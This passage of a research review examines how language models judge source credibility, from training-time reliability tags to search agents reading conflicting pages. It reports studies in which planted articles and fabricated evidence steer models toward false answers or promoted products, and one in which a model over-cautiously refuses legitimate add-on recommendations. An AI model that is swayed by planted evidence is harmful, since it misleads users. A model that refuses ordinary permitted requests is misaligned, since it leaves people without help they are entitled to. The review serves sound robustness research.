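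A marker can therefore gain authority over new claims if the model sees it confirmed across enough old ones. Sutradhar and Roger evidently thought it could lose authority too, since they included documents about true facts to stop their tag from becoming a sign of falsehood. They don't report what happens without these documents. The comparison with Krasheninnikov and colleagues is only partial, because Sutradhar and Roger's tag works while the model is reading it, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags changed what the model retained.

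The study may also help explain one exception in Slocum and colleagues' results. They trained a model on conversations instead of documents, with prompts that stated the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. The model didn't believe the facts afterwards. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. A simpler possibility is that the model had little need to store the facts because it could read them in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's model behaved similarly. At the training rate they chose, it believed the false facts only when the tag contained them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise found no implicit meta-learning when they put each definition in the same text as the question.

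Training a model to believe one false claim doesn't seem to make it believe false claims in general. Sutradhar and Roger counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in a model's internal activity as it processed a statement. A model that had learned one false fact from synthetic documents still registered other false facts as false. However, the same kind of training damaged its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, so the effects extended beyond the claim it was taught.

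Ordinary pretraining partly resembles both experiments. A well-known source makes thousands of claims, so a model has many chances to learn how well they agree with other text. But the signs of credibility are scattered through the page and only loosely connected with accuracy, and a new technical claim may have nothing to contradict it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, and regard reproducing the effect with real training data as important future work. Their experiments make it plausible that a model could learn to discount vendors' accuracy figures if the corpus contains enough independent tests of earlier products to outweigh the copies of the vendors' figures.

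## Does it help to tell a model where its training text came from?

Nearly every page collected from the web comes with its address, which identifies its source. Developers usually discard the address when they prepare training text. In metadata conditioning, they instead put the address or other information about a document in front of the document's text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used this procedure:

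1. Put the site's name before each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. Train the model to predict the document as usual, but leave the address out of the penalty. The model can use the address to predict the text, but gains nothing by predicting the address.
3. For the last 10% of training, use documents without addresses.

The second step made a small difference in early trials, where models that also had to predict the addresses did slightly worse on tests. The last step mattered much more. When the prompts had no address, a model that saw addresses until the end of training averaged 50.3% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Adding the last step raised the average to 56.7%.

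These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. This reduction and the gain of one percentage point are the same result, because gaining a point at that stage takes a great deal of extra text. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though they also found gains with other model sizes and two other collections of web text.

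### What a model gets from an address

After this training, a web address in the prompt can still change the model's answers. On a common-sense test with no worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Evidently, the model's default answers did not reflect everything it had learned, and some of that knowledge was linked to particular kinds of site.

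Invented addresses also helped. When the researchers made up a suitable one for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. No such site exists, so the model was presumably using the words in the name as a cue to credibility.

The site's name itself hardly seems to matter during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with its own fixed random string, the average was again 56.7%. When they kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", it fell to 56.2%. The main benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, but the experiments don't settle why this helps. The researchers suggest that the model may learn which groups are useful and give them more weight, which would be a step towards judging sources. Or it may just organise its knowledge better, without learning which groups are good.

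### Would a quality score work better?

A developer who wants a model to discount weak claims might prefer to label each page with a credibility score rather than its web address. The address only identifies the source, so the model would have to infer the source's track record from many pages.

The first comparison favored page addresses over quality scores. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the dataset selected for educational value. With full page addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores gave no speed-up, and neither did labels for topic and format. Adding the score to the address removed the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' schedule, perhaps because they used different data, models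 and tests.

The scores may have failed because they carried so little information. FineWeb-Edu had already dropped every page below 3 on its five-point scale, so after rounding a label could only be 3, 4 or 5. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with more detailed labels.

| Label before each page | Possible labels | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
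| Full web address | Unlimited | 47.7% |
| Site name only | Many | 47.2% |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6% |
| Quality score, one decimal place | About 26 | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 576 | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | Unlimited | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens, the same on every page | 1 | 47.1% |

The more detailed scores saved as much data as the addresses, which overturns the earlier finding about quality scores. Fan and colleagues conclude that fine detail makes a label useful. Their results don't fully fit this conclusion, since 576 topic labels did nothing, while 26 scores helped and so did five tokens that carried no information. The differences are one point at most, so I would not put much weight on the order of the labels. For credibility, labeling text only as "reliable" or "unreliable" might lose a signal that a finer scale would preserve.

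They also tried putting labels after the text and training the model to predict them. The best of these labels reduced the data needed by about 20%. A credibility label in that position would train the model to estimate credibility, but only from clues on the page.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from quality labels. A language model scored documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, efficiency, and the density and accuracy of their facts. The researchers turned the overall score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and included the label in the penalty. They labelled only the mathematics and programming documents, about 15% of the data. A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained this way from scratch, averaged 48.7% on eight tests, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. On one set of school mathematics problems,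 its score rose from 35.8% to 50.2%.

The benefit seems to depend on asking the model for good work. When Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematics or programming text, the labels helped if the test prompt included one, but otherwise the model did about as well as one that had never seen labels. It had apparently learned to tell good documents from bad ones, but not to rely less on the bad ones by default.

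Accuracy was also only part of one of the five ratings, and the judge was given only the document, so it could miss an unsupported figure just as a quality classifier can. Cui and colleagues found the scores noisier on ordinary web pages, where most vendors make their claims, than on mathematics and code.

At least one large released model was trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model trained on texts that were each preceded by labels for type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict the labels as well as the text. After that, the labels stayed in the input but no longer counted towards the training loss. The paper's pretraining comparisons concern the model's architecture, so they don't show how much the labels contributed.

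### Why short prompts can suffer

Labels can also make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages, where the researchers knew exactly what each label meant. They built strings of symbols in five stages, choosing between two sets of rules at each stage, which gave 32 possible grammars. A label listed some or all of the five choices. Half the training strings had labels.

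The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

| Choices listed in the label | Success after 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

To see why, it helps to split the prediction into two parts:

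P(continuation given prompt) = Σ P(continuation given prompt and source) × P(source given prompt)

The sum runs over the possible sources, here the grammars. When a label gives the source, the model gets good practice at the first factor but less at working out the source from the text. It does well on a long prompt, which makes the source obvious, but five symbols give it little evidence of the source. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by training simple classifiers to read the grammar from the models' internal activity. For models trained with three or five choices in the label, the classifiers did little better than guessing after five symbols, but the gap had largely closed by 50.

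Real language gives many more clues than these strings do, so the collapse to zero probably exaggerates the danger. But the first study by Fan and colleagues found something similar with web text. When the prompt included five worked examples, their address-trained model scored 47.8% and the ordinary one 46.7%. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Someone who asks a model how accurate the monitor is will usually type one short sentence, which is closer to the prompt with no examples.

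### An earlier result about junk

Some of the interest in web addresses goes back to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which measured how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and found that a model could store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter, a limit it reached after training on each fact about a thousand times.

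Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, and with both the token and 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. Nobody told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn by themselves which sites are rich in knowledge.

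The junk was as true as the useful text, so this is not a result about reliable sources. Both consisted of biographies of invented people, but the useful biographies were repeated, while the junk covered 100 million other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for a model to remember. When the researchers instead filled the junk with the same thousand people over and over, it did no harm, even without a marker.

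The token therefore marked the text that was worth memorising because it would come up again. By that standard, the monitor post and its twenty copies are more useful than the laboratory's single report, which is closer to junk. The junk text also never contradicted the useful biographies, so the models never had to choose between conflicting claims.

### Learning faster and believing less

Experiments have repeatedly tested whether labels help a model learn more from the same amount of text. The results mostly show that they do, although the gains are often small and depend on the label and the prompt. None of these studies directly tested the separate claim that labels make a model discount false statements from poor sources.

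The monitor example shows how the first could hold without the second. Suppose a model has learned perfectly which sites report 99% and which report 70%. If a prompt begins with the laboratory's address, the model will answer 70%. If a buyer just asks the question, the formula above applies, and the model has to infer what kind of page it is continuing. If it weights each kind by its frequency in the training data, the company's post and its copies outweigh the laboratory's report, just as they would have without addresses. The addresses let the model keep the two answers apart, but someone still has to know which address to put in the prompt.

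Gao and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Adding web addresses to the training text raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But stricter data selection and 80 billion extra tokens of ordinary training each raised it to 37.8%, so most of the gain may reflect better learning in general. With at most a thousand questions and a single training run, the remaining 0.7 points could easily be chance.

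Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, come closer to testing whether a model can choose between rival answers by source. They trained models on news articles labelled with web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. They counted how often changing the country in the prompt moved the model towards the right answer for each country. The labels raised this from 21.4% to 24.1% of question pairs in models with 3 billion parameters, and from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion. Most of the switching therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, which models trained without the labels could also use. The test also differs from the monitor example, where a good model should come to doubt one of the answers, because here both answers were correct in their own country and a good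 model should keep both.

Web addresses may still help with this, because the random reliability tags did affect how much models learned from a source, and a web address is a tag that stays the same across everything a site publishes. To test this, researchers would have to give models new claims from sites with good and bad records, then ask about those claims without mentioning the sites.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes a more direct approach of training models on falsehoods that carry explicit negative labels and corrections. The corrections may matter more than the labels, since warnings at the top of synthetic documents did little to stop models from believing the documents. But someone must already know which claims are false and what the right answers are. That is possible for well-known myths, but nobody could yet write the correction for the monitor's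 99%.

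## What sways a model when the pages in front of it disagree?

A buyer asks a model with web search how accurate the monitor is, and the search software puts the company's post, two copies of that post and the laboratory's report into the context. The model has to answer 99%, answer 70%, or explain the conflict. Researchers study this step by supplying the texts and changing one thing at a time, such as the name at the top of a page. These experiments leave out the separate problems that arise when the model chooses its own searches.

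### Relevance

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment with real web pages. They searched Google for pages on both sides of disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They then showed a model one paragraph for yes and one for no, told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported, counting both orders and at least five different opposing paragraphs.

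For four of the five models, all but GPT-4, paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often. The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs, and compared each edit with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone neutral either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence identifying the question the text addressed raised the win rate substantially.

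The models were arguably right to ignore the references, since the editing model had added them without doing any research. The weight they gave to relevance is harder to defend. A model should pass over a page that doesn't address the question, but when both pages address it, a closer match isn't evidence that a page is true, because any publisher can get one by restating the question. The monitor company's post probably gives the accuracy figure in its first line, while the laboratory's report may open with a paragraph about test sets.

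These models are now old, and the paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so the experiment couldn't show whether the source mattered.

### The name on the page

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the source on its own, using invented facts so that nothing a model remembered could settle the matter. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, products, buildings and the like. The two tables in a pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and both values were plausible. Thirteen open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose answer A or B. The researchers measured source preference, a model's tendency to side with one kind of source when two conflict, as

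P(A, with sources shown) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.7 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 0.2. Subtracting the 0.5 removes any preference for A unrelated to the source.

All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. The order held when models could reply that the question had no answer, though most seldom did.

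For many of these facts the order is sensible. A civil registry is a more reliable source for dates of birth than a stranger on social media. The order is a poorer guide to technical claims, where the person who ran the test may know more than any newspaper. Schuster and colleagues mention an old study by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss in which American readers found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The experiment on models had no vendors or laboratories among its sources, so it doesn't show whether a model would believe a vendor or a laboratory about a monitor.

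Telling a good newspaper from a bad one is also harder than telling a newspaper from a stranger. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with 132 real news sites, half of them reliable according to a composite of existing ratings. They asked 13 models for a number, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984, then said that one of the sites gave a different number and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, how far the models changed their answers had almost no relation to the site's reliability. The site's popularity had about twice as much effect, but that was still small. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true numbers, but no better at moving towards numbers from reliable sites. Several simple instructions helped, including asking a model to rate the site before answering.

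A site's popularity reflects its accuracy only if readers notice mistakes and leave because of them. The Google team's accuracy scores were weakly correlated with popularity. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the sites chatbots cite rank higher in traffic than their search results as a whole, and interpreted this as a preference for authoritative sources, though it may only be a preference for well-known ones.

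### Knowing which source is better

A model may recognise the more reliable source and still not support its claim. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and each had a record of how often its earlier reports had proved right. In separate conversations, they asked which source had the better record and which claim the model would support. Then they swapped the two sources' records. The table shows the results for six of the models.

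| Model | Picked out the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

A source with a good record can still make a mistake, so no single choice here is wrong. But a model whose choices don't change at all when the records are swapped is ignoring evidence that it can plainly read. Whether sources were independent hardly affected GPT-6 Sol's choices, possibly because it always followed the record. Always following the record would be a fault when a source with a slightly better record disagrees with several independent ones.

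The weight a model gives to evidence can change. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of the record by 39 and 47 points, compared with a structured list of the same evidence.

A source's real name can strongly affect a model's choice even when the model is given no track record for that source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models chose among three news articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the larger models' choices shifted with the names. In some cases the name outweighed the content entirely. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. However,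 the models were choosing which article to recommend, not judging which was true.

Some of Khan and colleagues' findings are reassuring. Across 12 models, a health paper was chosen 96% of the time when it carried the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but a computer vision paper with the same label was chosen only 19% of the time. Models also consistently favoured sources with a higher H5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The effect of follower counts varied, with some models favouring sources with more followers and others favouring those with fewer.

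A respected source's name is evidence of a page's credibility only if that source wrote the page. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its handle on the social network X, apparently because the model didn't link the handle to the service. The model could therefore treat an impostor's handle as more genuine than the real one.

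### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then had a government agency, the most favoured source, contradict social media users, the least favoured, and gave the users' version more of the context.

| How the users' version appeared | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
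| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 |

Both arrangements with a repeated table reversed the preference, and the models favored social media over the government. With a single table and two names, they still favored the government. The models responded mostly to the extra text and hardly to the second user, which is nearly the opposite of the weighting implied by the likelihood ratios, where a second user counts for more than a second copy. The models also preferred a repeated fact with no source to an attributed one.

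The effect may not be universal. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested repetition in a simulated social media feed and found four patterns across models. In one, repetition made the model slightly sceptical but did not change its judgement of whether claims were true.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. They had more success with training, using two copies of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters:

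1. Freeze one copy, the teacher, and show it a pair of conflicting tables without repetition.
2. Show the other copy, the student, the same pair both with and without a repeated table.
3. Adjust the student until its answer probabilities match the teacher's in both cases.

The training penalty is

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A further 200 training steps used only the first term, to protect the original preferences.

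The researchers trained the student on conflicts between newspapers and named people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also prompted it to consider credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt. When an unattributed fact competed with a government one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The ordinary preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model kept 72.5% of it. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

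This is a good result for so little training, and it carried over to kinds of source that the student had never seen. But it comes from one small model choosing between tables, with no chance to reason first. As Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, software could have deleted the duplicate tables instead. Reworded copies are harder to handle, since deletion misses them, and the training didn't include any. The method also trains the student to reproduce its earlier answers, including the mistakes. And if two laboratories independently measured 70%, their tables might look like duplicates, so a model that had learned to ignore the second would lose some of the best evidence available.

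### Order and date

A text can gain an advantage just by coming first in the context. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models 5,781 sets of conflicting texts. When one side was misinformation, the best model, GPT-5, answered correctly 61.5% of the time. In another task, models summarised sets of about three texts on different things with the same name. The first text accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries.

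A high search ranking partly reflects relevance and popularity, so it is weak evidence of credibility at best, and the professional fact-checkers treated it that way. Models' own position bias seems to be shrinking. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering depended less on where the right document appeared. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing the order of the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, but shifted those of GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6 by one point or less.

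A model has better reason to consider dates. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models follow the more recent evidence more consistently than they follow explicit statements about reliability. Preferring recent evidence is reasonable for facts that change, and a monitor's accuracy may well change with a new version. But the date that matters is when somebody made the measurement, because a copy of the company's post that went up yesterday is dated later than the laboratory's report without containing newer information.

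### Statistics that can't be right

The monitor company could also make its claim look better supported by adding some statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how closely models examine such details. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of, for example, the share of customers a firm retains. In one case an analyst claimed 49% while the others averaged about 82%. The researchers measured reliance on the analyst as

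(model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and a score of 1 means it followed the analyst. A model that answered 60% would score (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67.

In some versions, the analyst described a sound method and gave a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 customers, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Yet across the experiment's three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Over all six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. But technical jargon from the wrong field barely increased the analyst's influence.

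Opus 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time it reviewed the retention claim alone. In the chat, it questioned the interval in its written reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in about two thirds of those it still endorsed the analyst.

A prompt to think critically didn't help. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.64 to 0.19, but also lowered its reliance on valid ones from 0.72 to 0.42. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 on impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 on valid ones. Still, writing the checklist requires knowing the errors in advance.

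Some fabricated evidence contains no error a reader could find. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 fabricate support for 4,800 false claims. One instance of the model drafted the evidence, a second looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the text to remove them. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The refined evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 with no evidence to 3.91 with evidence that had gone through three rounds of refinement. Evidence from an earlier, cruder method lowered the average slightly, from 1.94 to 1.72.

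Human experts judged 89.5% of the refined evidence credible, so people share this weakness with models. A reader who can't look anything up has some reason to believe an unfamiliar claim that comes with plausible support. That reason is weaker the more often people fabricate such support, and language models have made fabrication easy. As a defence, the researchers had another model infer the possible intent behind the evidence and issue a warning, which consistently reduced the rise in belief. A warning like this is useful only if it has little effect on how models treat honest evidence, as was true of the checklist for GPT-5.4 but not for Sonnet.

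A correct second page can also protect a model from a false one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, found that models kept to what they knew far more often when they saw a correct text with the false one than when they saw the false text alone. When the false text was alone, an encyclopedic or scientific style misled models more on simple facts, while a news style or confident wording misled them more on questions that combined several facts. So the worst context for the monitor is probably one that contains only the company's post.

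Most of these experiments do not show whether a model that changes its answer has weighed the source or was just swayed by persuasive text. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish the two. Researchers would keep the candidate answers fixed, vary the text's date, origin and persuasiveness independently, and count justified and unjustified changes of answer separately.

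### A site the model has never met

A new company's blog has no reputation for a model to draw on. In a 2025 audit by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, larger models often declined to rate little-known news sites, while smaller ones made more errors. The nine models' ratings agreed closely with one another (a rank correlation of 0.79) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50), so a second model's rating adds less information than it seems to.

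*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) compares a model's existing judgment of a site with a check of what the site publishes. The study used 60 sites with recent articles, half of them entirely new, which professional raters had sorted into three equal groups of low, medium and high credibility. Using its existing knowledge, GPT-5.5 chose the right group 56% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

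Their own system rated each site without being given its name. It searched Google for evidence about each article, classed the article as factual, mixed or misleading, and checked it for propaganda and political bias. Recent articles counted for more. An article from the site's latest year had a weight of 1, and one from two years earlier had a weight of 1/3. A simple decision tree then turned the totals into a rating, which was right for 92% of the sites.

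When GPT-5.5 read up to five articles from each of the full set of 300 sites without checking them, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 88% for the system. Part of the difference must come from training, because the system's decision tree had learned from the raters' labels and GPT-5.5 had not. The tree relied mainly on the share of factual articles, which is unsurprising because the raters put most weight on factual accuracy. It made almost no use of the site's rank in links and none of page design.

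The system needs enough articles from a site to rate it reliably. It rated Fox News as highly credible, while the raters gave it a low rating, because the dataset contained only one Fox article, which was accurate. Among the results the researchers examined closely, no site with eight or more articles got the wrong rating. Even with enough articles, a high rating for the monitor company's site would not show that the 99% figure is correct.

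## Do models that search the web check what they find?

In the experiments on conflicting pages, researchers chose what each model read. A search agent, a language model that runs searches and reads pages before it answers, can look for more pages itself. If it finds the monitor company's post, for example, it can search for independent tests. This behavior is hard to study on the live web because search results keep changing and a model may already know the answer.

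### One false article in an invented web

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided both problems by having GPT-5 invent four small webs. Together these contain 77 sites and 15,476 articles about fictional laws, companies and court cases. They made 43% of the sites unreliable and set each site's publishing rate independently of its reliability, so an agent couldn't judge a site by how often it published. They discarded any question that GPT-5, without searching, answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

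An agent could run a search or open an article in full, for up to 100 rounds. Each search returned ten results, each with a title, a short extract and the site's name. In half the runs, the software put one false article at the top of the first set of results, but the articles with the right answer were still available.

One question asks for the largest fine under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles on different sites say it is $2.5 million. The false article says $8.7 million, calls the lower figure a common mistake, and cites a study that no other article mentions. Four pages against one would give $2.5 million a probability of 0.9995 under the assumptions in the Google team's example about Barack Obama's nationality.

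| | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

The prompt told the agents to be sceptical and to compare several sources, but GPT-5 searched little more when the false article was present, averaging 6.61 tool calls per question compared with 6.45 without it. The agents' stated confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply. In one run on the question about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

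All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. The two smallest models answered almost no questions correctly even with ordinary results, which suggests that they could barely use the tools. GPT-5 also missed a third of the questions when nobody had planted anything, so part of the gap between its scores and the human scores comes from general difficulty in finding pages and combining their information.

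The human scores come from a small sample of questions from one of the four worlds. People used the same search tool as the agents and had similar instructions to distrust their sources. They answered each question under both conditions, with other questions in between, so someone may have remembered an answer from the first attempt. The score probably averages over several people, since 93% of 50 isn't a whole number. Shah and Ozgur present the comparison only as a check that the questions are solvable, and it seems good enough for that.

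The researchers suspect that agents treat a high position in the search results as a sign of strong evidence. The experiment can't show this, because the false article never appeared lower down. That article also differed from the true ones in other ways, since the researchers had it written for the question's topic and it explained away the right answer. Models in earlier experiments favoured text that closely matched the question, and something similar may have happened here.

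### Recommending what the search turns up

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, did vary the position. They wrote 44 questions asking for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced one or three of the real Google results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with unaltered results and six times with different kinds of fabricated material. The researchers counted how often the final answer recommended the promoted product or service.

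| Model | Endorsed the planted product |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% |

Hidden instructions to the model succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average. Developers have trained models to refuse such instructions. False evidence, which contains no instructions, did far more damage.

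The researchers also varied the number and position of the planted pages in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. The model endorsed the product in 39% of cases when one source supported it, 55% when two apparently separate sources did, and 77% when three did. Repeating a single source made little difference, as did moving the planted pages down the list. If other models behave the same way, the false article's content may have misled the agents in Shah and Ozgur's study, and its place at the top may have mattered less than Shah and Ozgur suspected.

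Repetition did sway Schuster and colleagues' models, but those were smaller and were choosing between two tables, so both results may be right. Counting sources is better than counting copies, but here the same people had fabricated all the sources.

The most resistant models seem to have resisted the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.90 searches per case, the most of the three, and was misled more often than the other two.

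Prior knowledge helps with questions about established products, but it would be little use for judging a monitor that came out last month. The invented webs are closer to the task of judging a new product. The difference between GPT-5's collapse there and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% here therefore doesn't mean that agents had largely solved the problem in between.

A model can also avoid endorsing bad products by rejecting legitimate ones too. In a smaller test, users asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight cases out of ten and gave a useful answer in none, while GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all ten. With planted results for an invented add-on, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.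 Claude's excessive caution may be specific to OpenClaw, since it didn't appear in a few similar tests with other tools.

With the most effective kind of planted material, 15% of the answers that didn't make a recommendation still moved noticeably towards the planted claim. Models may not catch such problems by reviewing their own answers. When they rated the credibility of their own misled answers about consumer technology, they gave an average of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that didn't know about the planted material gave the same answers an average of 0.30.

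That separate model was GPT-5.4-mini, which also drafted the planted pages and was one of the 13 models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgements on every case in a sample, so these overlapping roles probably didn't distort the results much. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026.

### Good sources, badly reported

In ordinary use, most pages an agent finds are not designed to mislead it, so the quality of its sources depends on everyday choices, such as whether to cite a health agency or a lifestyle blog.

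*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 sources returned for 100 questions by eight language models with search, three search tools built for AI, and Google. Each source was rated from 1 to 5 for relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, clarity of ownership, author accountability, institutional reputation and layout. GPT-5 came first with 89 out of 100 overall, and the other 11 systems scored between 78 and 83. GPT-5's sources were no more relevant than Google's top five results (3.92 against 3.95), but they scored higher for institutional reputation (4.74 against 4.23).

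Another language model gave these marks, judging from the page alone. Several of the eight measures, including layout, are close to the credibility heuristics that a publisher can fake. The model's marks for freshness differed from those of human graders by 0.91 points on average, more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the 12 systems on that measure. The senior author also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

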